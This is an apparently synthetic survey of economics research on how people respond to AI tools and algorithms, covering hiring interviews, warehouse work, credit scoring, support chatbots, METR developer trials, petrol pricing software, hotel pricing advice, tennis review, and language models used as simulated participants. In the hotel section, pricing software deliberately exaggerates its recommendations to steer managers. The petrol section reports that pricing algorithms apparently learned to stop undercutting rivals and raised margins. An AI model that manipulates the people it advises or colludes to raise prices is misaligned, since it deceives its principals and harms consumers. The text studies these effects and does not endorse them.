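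Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed after 30 days. Professional recruiters had forecast worse results. Since starts and 30-day stays rose by almost the same proportion, the additional recruits were about as likely to stay as the others.

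When given a choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI, which is direct evidence about behaviour. The rise in offers is harder to interpret. Transcripts of the AI interviews contained more information relevant to hiring, but this could be because applicants spoke more freely or because the software asked better questions. Recruiters also put more weight on a separate language test when the AI had done the interview.

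### Who assigns the work

Bai, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, ran a 15-day warehouse experiment with Alibaba. Alekseev and Strobel classify the experiment as natural. The algorithm did none of the warehouse work itself. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, the experiment took place in 2019 and covered 50 workers and nearly 4,500 lists of items to collect, which workers either got from a manager or called up on a device by scanning a bar code.

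Workers who scanned the code rated the process about one standard deviation fairer and worked 15.6% to 17.9% more efficiently. The lists were equally hard in both groups, so the gain must have come from the workers. They were paid by the hour, so they had no immediate financial reason to speed up. The largest gains came from workers who said they cared most about fairness, and Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* reports that Bai attributes the whole boost to the perception of fairness.

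The sample of fifty workers is small, but a second experiment with different workers gave similar results. The baseline for the gain is a bigger uncertainty, because both methods were new to the workers. Before the experiment, they took printed lists from a pile on a table. They may have sped up because they trusted the device, or slowed down because they suspected the manager of favouring others.

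In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly assigned analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency to receive their cases from managers or from an algorithm. The algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. A separate, simpler change, giving analysts a suggested completion date, raised that share by about 4 points.

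The two results are compatible because the managers had different roles. Alibaba's managers handed out random lists, so taking them out removed no judgement. In Peru, managers used their discretion to assign cases, and the algorithm replaced that discretion. The Peruvian result therefore reflects both analysts' reactions to the algorithm and a different allocation of work.

Alibaba's packers often overrode their software by putting an order in a larger box than it recommended. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022) tested a new version that predicted when packers would do this and adjusted its recommendation in advance. For the orders it targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing time fell by 4.5%. Packers may have used the same boxes as before and overridden the software less often only because its recommendations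 were closer to what they would have chosen anyway.

### Credit scores and effort at a Colombian bank

In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) measured how people respond to a tool before it gives them any output. They worked with BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to very small businesses. The tool was a statistical model, built in 2010, that predicted the risk of default.

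At BancaMia, a loan officer visits the business and collects the information, for instance by counting the tables a restaurant serves at lunch. A committee that includes the officer and the branch manager then accepts or rejects the application. If it can't decide, it refers the case to a regional manager or sends the officer back for more information, and both take time. The score used only information already in the committee's file.

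The trial began in late 2010 and ran for four months in eight branches. As the committee began discussing each application, a research assistant drew a random number that put the application in one of three groups. The committee saw no score, saw the score from the start, or made a provisional decision knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards.

Without a score, committees reached a decision on 89% of applications. Scores raised this by 4.6 percentage points, which removed about 40% of the undecided cases. Committees also spent 16% longer on each application, up from an average of 4.7 minutes. The extra time went mostly to applications that were slow to evaluate anyway, and the increases in time and decisions were both larger for bigger loans, which suggests that the score wasn't just a distraction.

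When committees had to decide provisionally, before seeing the score, the share of applications with a decision was 3.9 percentage points higher than without a score. After they saw the score, it was 5.2 points higher. About 75% of the gain therefore came before the score could inform anybody, and committees hardly ever changed their decisions afterwards. Alekseev and Strobel mistakenly describe this share of the gain as a 75% increase in output.

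This is strong evidence that the score changed how people worked as well as what they knew. Paravisini and Schoar can't say exactly why, but since bonuses didn't depend on the score, they suggest that members cared about their reputation, and that a score everyone could see made a decision easier to defend if the loan later went bad.

The 75% figure is weaker evidence because the provisional decision was not binding and nobody outside the committee saw it, which may have made it easier for members to give one. The gap between 3.9 and 5.2 points is too small to distinguish from chance. The committees knew about the trial, which makes it a framed field experiment in List's scheme.

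### AI suggestions for customer support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. An assistant built on GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, suggested replies and links to documentation, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The main rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021, so the results describe a system several generations old.

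Although Alekseev and Strobel list this as a natural AI experiment, the main result comes from the tool's gradual rollout, not from random assignment. The company did randomise a pilot of about 50 workers in August 2020, but the researchers had no data on its control group. During the rollout, workers on the same team got the tool at different times because each needed a three-hour training session, only two trainers were available, and the budget was limited.

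The raw figures are misleading. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 chats per hour and those who never got it resolved 1.7, a gap of 47%. But the first group had already resolved 2.0 before it got the tool. The researchers therefore compared changes over time with this regression:

resolutions per hour = agent + month + experience + β · AI + ε

The agent term removes lasting differences between agents, the month term removes changes that affect everyone (such as tax season), and the experience term removes the improvement that comes with time in the job. AI equals 1 once an agent has the tool, and β is the estimated effect of having it. The estimate was 0.30 chats per hour, or 15% of the earlier average of 1.97. Managers chose who was trained first, which could have inflated the figure if they favoured agents who were about to improve. An estimate based instead on the date each agent's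 team first got the tool was larger, at 0.55.

| Agents | Change in chats resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | +0.30 (15%) |
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) |
| Most skilled fifth | no significant change |
| Less than a month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | no change |

The company that built the assistant had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those by top performers. Its suggestions were therefore based on methods that the best agents already used but new agents could learn from. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

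Part of the 15% gain must come from the tool's own output, since an agent who accepts a suggested reply has less to write. Agents accepted 38% of suggestions on average. Those who followed the suggestions most closely in the first month gained nearly 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed them least. But agents chose how far to follow the tool, so other differences between them may explain some of this gap.

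Software failures provide better evidence about whether the agents themselves learned. When the assistant went down, agents who had been using it still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they had it. The benefit grew with months of use and appeared only among agents who had followed its suggestions closely. These agents had apparently learned something they could use without help. But failures were rare, so these estimates are noisy, and customers may have had different problems at those times.

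The most skilled agents followed the suggestions more and more, even though their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these agents may have taken the easier option instead of working out a better reply. This resembles Dell'Acqua's experiment, in which recruiters with a more accurate algorithm checked less. Customers also became politer and asked for a manager less often.

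### Software developers in 2025

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 in which AI tools seemed to have the opposite effect. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

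The developers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%. METR also consulted economists, who predicted a 39% saving, and machine-learning researchers, who predicted 38%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Dubach's blog post *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%.

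Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences between fast and slow developers can't explain the result. The result depends on both the quality of the tools' code and developers' choices about when to use them, how long to wait and how much to correct. Developers might have lost less time with the same software if they had abandoned poor suggestions sooner. The mistaken estimates were the developers' own errors, and they are a reason to distrust surveys that ask employees how much time AI saves them.

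According to Fortune, the researchers tied the slowdown to the tools available at the time and didn't rule out that later ones would help. The tools available then are now well out of date.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR (2026) started a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In February 2026, it announced that the data no longer gave a reliable estimate of AI's effect, mainly because many more developers had declined to take part. They didn't want to do some of their tasks without AI. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reported that METR couldn't repeat the study, which overstates the problem. Dubach gives results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

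| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returning from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Newly recruited | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals include no effect at all. METR thinks that the true savings are probably larger, because of who refused.

A hypothetical group of ten developers illustrates the bias. Each has a task that takes ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour for six of them and five hours for the other four, so the average saving is 2.6 hours, or 26%. If the four who benefit most decline to take part because they might have to work without AI, the experiment includes only the other six and finds a saving of 10%.

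Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because people refuse before they are assigned. The comparison is still fair for those who take part, but they no longer represent developers in general. If people instead agreed to take part and then dropped out because they didn't get the assignment they wanted, the two groups would also differ from each other, so even the comparison among those who remained would be unreliable.

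Participants can cause the same bias by choosing which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, the experiment missed the largest time savings even for people who took part.

The size of the bias is uncertain, since someone might refuse to work without AI because it makes work less tiring, even if it makes it no faster. The developers in the first trial liked their tools enough to believe, wrongly, that the tools saved time. It is still plausible that the estimates are too low, and O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* treats them as a likely lower bound.

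METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. The cut probably changed who took part, in a direction that is hard to predict. Time also became harder to measure. If a developer sets an AI agent to work on one task and spends the same hour on another, recording an hour for each task counts that hour twice and makes AI look slower than it is.

Experiments in other occupations could lose their AI-free control group in the same way, or because employees in that group use a chatbot on their phones. People who have relied on AI for years may also have become worse at working without it, in which case a control group would no longer show what work was like before AI. Researchers can instead compare a new tool with an older one, but this measures the gain from an upgrade rather than the effect of having AI at all. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided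 these problems because the assistant was scarce and thousands of agents hadn't yet got used to it.

### Spillovers between colleagues

A comparison between treated and untreated workers assumes that the treatment doesn't affect the untreated ones. Colleagues talk, copy each other and share customers, so this assumption often fails. Economists call an effect on the untreated group a spillover.

The Colombian trial shows how large the resulting error can be. Each committee handled some applications with scores and some without. In the first month, committees were 8 percentage points more likely to decide when they had a score. By the third month, the difference was no longer detectable, because they were also deciding more often without one. Paravisini and Schoar think that members had learned to guess the score from the file. A trial that started measuring in the third month would have found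 no effect, although the score had changed how the committees handled every application.

For this reason, Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with similar branches outside the trial. Scores didn't change the number of loans issued, but they lowered the risk of default and made lending more profitable. The extra decisions committees made were ones that regional managers would otherwise have made, or that the committees would have reached in a second round. Comparing whole branches avoids most spillovers, but it leaves few units to compare, and these eight were not chosen at random.

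Spillovers can also make a tool look better than it is. In the software company, chats went to whichever agent was available. If agents with the assistant finished sooner and took more chats when few customers were waiting, their colleagues might have had fewer left to resolve per hour. The measured gap would then include some work that had only moved from one agent to another. In the warehouse, workers who got their lists from a manager might have felt worse treated after noticing others using the device.

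Some changes in behaviour may appear only once a whole team has an AI tool. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some of several thousand office workers an AI assistant built into their email, document and meeting software. Those who used it spent at least two fewer hours a week on email, but their time in meetings did not detectably change. People can answer email faster on their own, but they need others to agree to shorten a meeting. An experiment that gives a tool to scattered individuals can't show what would happen if everybody had it.

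### What firms allow researchers to publish

Researchers usually need a firm's permission to run a trial and publish the results. Alekseev and Strobel write that natural AI experiments rarely become public, and that only a fraction of the thousands of tests that technology companies run produce general knowledge about how people respond to AI.

Suppose four firms test the same assistant and find that output changes by −10%, 0%, +10% and +20%, an average of +5%. If only the two firms with gains allow publication, readers see an average of +15%, even though both published studies are sound. Nobody knows how much this selection distorts the average in real trials, because the unpublished results are unavailable.

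Firms also choose what to test, and they tend to pick tools they expect to work. The software company introduced its assistant widely only after the pilot, so if the tool had failed there, the study of 5,172 agents would probably never have happened. Neither that company nor the Chinese lender is named in the research, which makes it hard for others to check the setting or repeat the work.

Some unfavourable results get published even when a study needs a company's consent. Choi and colleagues reported that the lender's AI callers collected less money than human callers and did lasting damage to repayment. They also found that the AI callers were less cost-effective on all but the smallest debts, even after counting the wages saved. METR recruited developers directly, so it didn't need an employer's approval. It reported a slowdown that contradicted nearly everyone's forecasts and published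 reasons to distrust its own follow-up.

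## Observation of algorithms already in use

Petrol station chains are unlikely to randomise their pricing software so that economists can check whether it raises prices. To study such cases, researchers use existing records, such as published prices, payrolls or ball-tracking data, and look for a comparison that can replace random assignment.

### Comparing changes over time

Suppose that some petrol stations started using pricing software in 2017. A station's margin is the gap between its retail price without taxes and the wholesale price. These are invented average margins, in cents per litre:

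| | 2016 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations that adopted in 2017 | 7.0 | 8.5 | +1.5 |
| Stations that never adopted | 8.0 | 8.8 | +0.8 |

The difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the non-adopters' margins from the change in the adopters' margins, which gives 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 cents. The adopters' 1.5-cent rise alone would overstate the software's effect, because margins also rose elsewhere. Comparing the two groups only in 2018 would suggest that it lowers margins by 0.3 cents, because the adopters already had lower margins before they adopted the software. The study of customer support agents described earlier used the same idea with many more groups and dates.

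The estimate is right only if the adopters' margins would also have risen by 0.8 cents without the software, an assumption economists call parallel trends. If the adopters were in growing towns where margins would have risen by 1.2 cents anyway, the software added only 0.3 cents. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the software, but they can check whether the two groups' margins moved together before 2017. Spillovers can also hide part of the software's effect, because non-adopters may raise their prices in response to a neighbouring adopter, and the resulting rise in their margins is subtracted from the estimate.

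Researchers who doubt the assumption can use an instrument, which is something outside the stations' control that affects margins only by changing which stations adopt the software. Suppose that one petrol brand subsidises the software and 40% of its stations adopt it, while only 10% adopt it at a brand without a subsidy. Average margins across all stations then rise by 0.24 cents more at the first brand than at the second. If the subsidy affected margins only through the software, the extra 30% of stations that adopted it must account for the whole difference, so the software raised their margins by an average of 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8 cents.

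### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied the German petrol market, where stations must report every price change to a public authority within a minute. The reports showed each station's prices but not whether it used pricing software, which firms rarely reveal (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022). The researchers therefore inferred software use from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

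A draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, covers 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018 and describes the procedure:

1. For each station and week, the researchers calculated how often it changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival's change.
2. For each of these measures, a statistical test picked the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply.
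3. If at least two of the three measures changed within four weeks of each other, the researchers counted the station as an adopter.

For example, a station counts as an adopter if it goes from six price changes a day to nine in early June and starts responding to rivals faster two weeks later. A change in one measure alone might only mean that the station has a new manager. The procedure identified 3,323 adopters, about a fifth of all stations. More than half of them changed in the spring or summer of 2017, around the time a trade magazine reported that pricing software had become available in Germany.

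The adopters were in denser areas and faced more competitors than other stations, so a plain comparison could be misleading. The team's instrument was the share of a brand's other stations that had already adopted. Brands often help their stations with new technology, and a national decision to do so shouldn't depend on conditions at one station. This table gives the 2021 estimates, in cents per litre, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors:

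| Who adopted | Change in average margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any station | +0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| The only station in its postcode | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| A station with rivals in its postcode | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| One of two stations in a postcode | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Both stations in a postcode | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

The usual margin was about 8.3 cents, so the increase in the last row is 38%. Software that only predicted demand better should also raise margins at a station without rivals, and the researchers take the lack of a clear gain there as evidence that the software weakened competition. But the interval for lone stations includes the 0.9 cents that other stations gained, so the two-station comparison is better evidence. It also matches Werner's laboratory markets, where one program barely changed the price and two raised it a lot. The published version adds markets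 with three stations, where margins again rose only if every station adopted the software.

Human price-setters seem to have played little part in the increase. Stations without software didn't detectably change their margins after a rival adopted it. Where both stations had it, margins rose by a statistically uncertain 0.6 cents in the first six months and by 3.9 cents after a year. A station also became 18 percentage points more likely to match a rival's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to match an increase. In markets without adopters, the usually more expensive station undercut the other on about 10% of days, and this almost stopped once both adopted the software. The delay is consistent with programs gradually learning that undercutting is unprofitable, but the stations' owners may instead have taken a year to find profitable settings.

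Estimates of the increase in margins have changed from draft to draft. In a 2020 version, Assad reported a 28% rise where both stations adopted. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, put the increase at almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all adopted, and the average effect of adoption at about 15%, up from 9% earlier. By then, the team had replaced the size of price changes with two other measures, a station's responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. MSI's (2024) summary of a talk by Ershov gives 30%. In all versions, margins rise when every station adopts, but the size of the increase is uncertain. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on AI safety, cites 28% as the effect of adoption in two-station markets without stating that both stations had to adopt.

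### Doubts about who adopted

The researchers chose their three measures to capture what one software company, a2i, promised its customers. The trade magazine had reported that a2i's product was on sale in Germany, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active there. Another supplier, Kalibrate, had contracts with German brands, so such software was probably present in some form. Still, the researchers could tell from the records only that certain stations started to price differently.

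A station might also be mistaken for an adopter because it was reacting to a rival that had adopted. If this were common, both stations in a postcode would often seem to adopt together. But 390 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes had only one adopter throughout the period, and both stations seemed to adopt in the same month in only about 30. The estimates changed little without those 30, and they also held up when the team allowed only two weeks between changes, ignored the measure that depends on rivals, or left out Shell or Aral, two of the largest brands.

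The largest estimate also rests on little data, since both stations adopted an algorithm in only about 100 of the postcodes. Normann and colleagues argue that research can overstate the risk of collusion if it overlooks whether people choose to use an algorithm. In Germany, margins rose where both stations in a pair had adopted one, and most pairs had not reached that point.

The most serious doubt is about the instrument, which is valid only if a brand's decisions affect margins through the software alone. A brand that told its stations to change prices more often and aim for higher margins would produce the same pattern without any AI. The result depends on the instrument because the ordinary comparison of changes over time, without it, found almost no effect on margins. Assad and colleagues had expected this, because adopters differ from other stations and mislabelling some stations makes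 any real effect look smaller.

As a check, the team replaced each station's brand with an unrelated one and found no effect. That makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't rule out a change in the brand's policy. A better check used local broadband quality, since the software needs a fast connection and a brand's pricing policy doesn't affect the local network. This gave somewhat larger estimates for individual stations. The broadband data were too coarse to distinguish two stations in the same postcode, so the team couldn't check the two-station result this way.

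Repeating the study now would mean studying a market with different rules, because a new German law lets petrol stations raise their prices only once a day (Rengier and Preetz, 2026, *Tackling High Fuel Prices*).

### Hotel managers and price recommendations

One supplier told its customers that 80% to 90% of petrol station owners leave the software in its default mode. In other industries, managers still make the decisions. In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2026) used detailed hotel room price records to study managers who receive advice from an algorithm. The managers found it burdensome to keep changing prices. *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a summary from PLUS, Wagner's university in Salzburg, attributes this to the large number of recommendations.

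The effort of changing a price creates a conflict of interest, because the software's goal doesn't include that effort. Suppose a room is priced at €100 a night, the most profitable price is €106, and a price d euros away from the best one loses d² / 10 euros of profit. Keeping the price at €100 loses €3.60. If the manager regards a price change as €5 worth of trouble, an honest recommendation of €106 isn't worth following. If the software recommends €108 and the manager believes it, keeping the price at €100 seems to lose €6.40, so the manager makes the change. The room then sells at €108, which loses only €0.40.

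Exaggerated recommendations can therefore earn the hotel more than honest ones, even though the price still ends up slightly wrong. A manager who notices the exaggeration will start to give the advice less weight. In Garcia and colleagues' model, where both sides act strategically, the recommendations are biased and managers set prices that are less profitable than they could be. The researchers also used the model to estimate what hotels would gain by letting the algorithm set prices directly.

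Researchers can't easily tell from a hotel's records whether a manager ignores recommendations because there are too many or because the manager distrusts algorithms. The remedies differ, since better explanations might persuade a distrustful manager but would only give a busy manager more to read. Workload can't be the only reason people ignore such advice, because laboratory participants who had a single price to set each round also followed the program's advice only in part.

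### Tennis umpires under electronic review

An algorithm can change people's decisions without giving them advice. Professional tennis began using Hawk-Eye review in March 2006. Officials still call each ball in or out, but players can challenge a few calls per set. The system then shows on a stadium screen where the ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied how officials' first calls changed once a machine could publicly overturn them.

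Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could use it to challenge calls, so the researchers could judge calls by the same standard in both periods. They compared 109 men's singles matches without review and 589 with it. Since a match's final record includes Hawk-Eye's corrections, they combined ball positions with lists of challenges to reconstruct the officials' original calls.

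When their calls could be reviewed, officials called more close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share they wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points.

Officials seem to have shifted towards wrong "in" calls, probably because the rules make them easier to correct. If an official wrongly calls a ball in during a rally, reversing the call settles the point. A wrong "out" call stops play, so after a reversal the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players can dispute that decision too. A lower chance of being exposed can't explain the shift, because among balls within 100 mm of the line, review corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls and only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls.

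There is also no evidence that officials became careless because the machine would catch their errors. For balls within 100 mm, the rate of wrong first calls was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment did check less when they had a more accurate algorithm, but their mistakes were not shown to a crowd, as the officials' were.

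The tournaments did not adopt review at random, and nearly all matches without it came earlier, so there are few matches without review from the same years to compare with. The two error rates moved in opposite directions, which partly makes up for this, because both should have moved in the same direction if officials had simply got better or worse. The change just outside the line exceeded the change just inside it by 14.5 points (p = 0.034). Among tournaments observed both with and without review, the gap was 10.2 points and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.152), partly because so few matches remained.

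Evidence from within matches supports the main result. After Hawk-Eye publicly reversed a call, officials shifted their later close calls away from that kind of mistake, and the shift was larger after a wrong "out" call. But players choose when to challenge, so this isn't a clean test either. The data also can't show whether officials were reacting to a machine in particular, since a panel of human reviewers with slow-motion video might have had the same effect. Two 2026 studies of a new challenge system in American baseball, cited by Almog and colleagues, also found that umpires adjusted their decisions.

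An organisation deciding whether to buy such a system might apply it to past decisions and count the errors it would have caught. This assumes that people will keep making the same errors. Almog and colleagues calculate that, if every remaining error is equally harmful and corrections are free, the officials' response justifies spending about 32% more on review than that method suggests. If a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call, the officials' response makes review worth less.

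### Chatbots and pay

A worker's pay depends on everything they do at work and on what other employers would offer them, whereas a price or a line call is a single decision. In 2025, Humlum and Vestergaard combined a survey of Danish workers in 11 occupations with payroll records to see whether chatbots had changed earnings. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that they found higher productivity but no significant effect on earnings or hours.

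That result can be consistent with the 15% gain among customer support agents. Suppose that an office worker spends a fifth of the week writing and that a chatbot cuts writing time by 40%. If the worker uses it for half of this writing, it saves 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4% of the working week. If the employer passes on a tenth of that gain, pay rises by 0.4%, or €16 on a monthly salary of €4,000. Ordinary pay rises and job changes would easily hide a difference of that size.

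The employer may pass on little of the gain because pay depends on what a worker could earn elsewhere. Someone who is faster than everyone else can ask for more, but being fast with a chatbot is no advantage if every applicant has the same one. Workers may also keep part of the gain themselves, for example by taking longer over difficult tasks, and that part would not appear in output or pay.

Comparing users with non-users can also miss changes that affect both groups. If chatbots let firms employ fewer writers and every writer's pay falls by 2%, users still earn the same as non-users, so the comparison shows no effect. This would be an equilibrium effect, a change that appears only once many firms have adopted a technology and adjusted to one another.

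Other studies compare occupations that differ in how much of their work a language model could do, and their results conflict. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* found that earnings rose in more exposed occupations, with little or no discernible effect on unemployment. It also describes a 2025 study by Dominski and Lee that linked greater exposure to lower employment and shorter hours. A third study, by Brynjolfsson and others, used records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose. Wages hardly differed between more and less exposed occupations.

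The ADP and Danish results could both be right. A firm that needs fewer beginners can stop hiring them without cutting anyone's pay, and a survey of employed people misses those who weren't hired. But Denmark and the United States have different labour markets, and exposure measures what a model could do in a job, not whether anyone uses it. If software companies hired less for another reason, such as higher interest rates, the number of exposed jobs would also fall. The contrast with older workers in the same occupations weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because firms cutting costs often stop recruiting beginners first. All these results date from 2025 and describe the effects of earlier tools.

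### What market records miss

Financial markets produce some of the most detailed records, but these usually contain only orders and trades. Asparouhova and colleagues point out that a "taker" robot leaves no trace until an offer meets its price and it trades. Suppose a robot will sell shares to anyone who bids $50. If people know about it, they may stop buying at $48 because they expect the price to stall. The robot has then changed the market without trading, and a researcher with every order and trade on record would see no sign of it.

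In their laboratory, where they could see every robot, up to 40% of the robots that students launched were takers. They compare this with Menkveld's 2013 study of real markets, in which takers started only one in five trades involving robots. They attribute the difference to robots that were present but didn't trade. This is plausible, but the first figure is a share of robots and the second a share of trades, so the two would differ even with complete records if takers traded less often than other robots.

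Field studies have linked trading algorithms to narrower bid–ask spreads, whereas Asparouhova and colleagues found wider spreads in early periods. They note that firms don't adopt algorithms at random, which may confound the field results. An outside event can help with this problem, and the New York Stock Exchange's closure of its trading floor during the COVID-19 pandemic let Brogaard and colleagues compare prices with and without human floor traders. They concluded in 2023 that the floor traders had contributed significantly to the quality of prices. But the pandemic also disrupted markets in many other ways, so this comparison needs the same caution as the petrol study's instrument.

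Market records can also miss people who leave. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe research on online auctions in which first-time bidders who lost to sniping programs became less likely to enter another auction. A researcher who studied only the remaining bidders would find people who cope well with the programs, partly because many who coped badly had left.

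## Language models in place of human participants

Field trials need a firm's consent, market records have gaps, and even a small laboratory experiment takes weeks and costs money. Some economists propose a cheaper method, describing an experiment to a language model and recording its choices. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) call the simulated person *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. No human takes part, so such a study falls outside Alekseev and Strobel's definition of an AI experiment. But if the model's answers matched people's, researchers could test far more designs.

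### Cheap pilots and many variations

Economists give *Homo economicus* some money, some information and a goal, and calculate its best choice. Horton and colleagues put the same details in a prompt, with goals such as "You only care about fairness between players", and let a language model choose. They expect its answers to resemble people's because its training text includes people haggling, discussing pay and reviewing what they bought, as well as much of published social science.

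The strongest case for using language models in place of people is to pilot an experiment before running it with people. In 1986, Kahneman and colleagues asked people about a shop that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm, and 82% thought this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues put the question to GPT-4 with four price increases and six assigned political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian, and collected 2,400 answers. The answers were more negative for larger increases and less negative for right-leaning personas. The political pattern largely held when the question was translated into ten languages, and it also held in ten versions that GPT-4 had written specifically to overturn it. The five experiments they simulated took minutes and cost very little.

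Such results could help a researcher decide which price increases to test on people, but they are less useful for estimating how much people disagree. In about half of the combinations of price and outlook, all 100 answers were identical, which would be very unusual in a human sample.

Models can also match people poorly unless the prompt gives them a persona. In a set of dictator games, Llama 3 70B tended to choose selfishly and three other models tended to choose the larger total payoff, while the original human participants were divided. Horton and colleagues then looked for the mix of selfish, fair and total-maximising personas that best matched the human choices. For GPT-4o, it was 53% selfish, 10% fair and 37% total-maximising.

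They tested these mixtures on two-stage games that they had not used to choose them. Across the four models, the mean squared error fell from 0.182 to 0.094, which means the typical error in the predicted share of people who choose an option fell from about 43 percentage points to 31. This is a clear improvement, but a researcher who needs to know whether 40% or 60% of people will share could not rely on the predictions.

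More capable models may be worse stand-ins for people. In a 2024 experiment by Oprea, participants valued a set of 100 boxes, some of which contained money. In one version they would receive the contents of a random box, and in the other the average of all the boxes, which involves no risk. People made similar errors in both, so Oprea attributed the errors to the difficulty of the calculation. When Horton and colleagues simulated this, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku made similar errors, but three stronger models often gave the correct value unless the prompt described them as very bad at maths. All five models are now old, and current ones calculate better. A researcher who wants a model to reproduce human errors may have to prompt for them, which requires knowing in advance what errors people make.

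Horton and colleagues compare simulations to the simplified models of economic theory, which help researchers decide what to look for. They do not treat simulations as evidence about people, and they say the results still need confirmation with human data. All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the code for their simulations.

### Markets made up only of models

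Asset markets are a demanding test of simulated participants, because human traders often produce bubbles. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) filled each market with 20 copies of one model. Every trader started with 100 units of cash and four shares. In each of 30 periods, cash earned 5% interest and a share paid either 0.4 or 1 unit, with equal probability. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14 units. A share's average payment of 0.7 units per period equalled the interest on 14 units of cash, so its fundamental value was always 14. The team also ran 19 markets with people.

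Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran nearly the same market for 20 periods with 14 models and no human participants. The table shows how far prices typically were from 14 units, calculated as the square root of each study's mean squared error.

| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Model with the largest gap | 5.1 (GPT-3.5) | 10.7 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
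| People | 20.7 | not tested |

Henning and colleagues concluded that models generally trade like textbook investors and warned against using them even for pilot studies, whereas Ouyang and Sui concluded that models reproduce the behaviour of human investors. They disagree partly because they used different tests of whether models match people. Ouyang and Sui looked for patterns that earlier studies had found in people, and their models expected recent price rises to continue, traded more when their forecasts differed, and were more likely to sell when the price was above what they had paid. Henning and colleagues compared the size of the mispricing. A market can show all of these patterns and still have much smaller bubbles than human markets, and even Llama 3.1's prices were only about half as far from 14 as those in the human markets.

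The selling pattern also has a simpler explanation. Ouyang and Sui treated traders' initial shares as bought for 14 units, which is also the fundamental value. A "gain" on these shares means the price is above what they are worth, which is a good reason to sell. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for traders' price forecasts, but a trader may sell an overpriced share whatever the forecast.

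The results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet conflict more directly, since both models priced the share much more accurately in the earlier study. The difference in prompts should have had the opposite effect. Ouyang and Sui told the models to be rational and stated that the share was always worth exactly 14. Henning and colleagues left the models to work out the value, although they warned them about paying more than 14 near the end.

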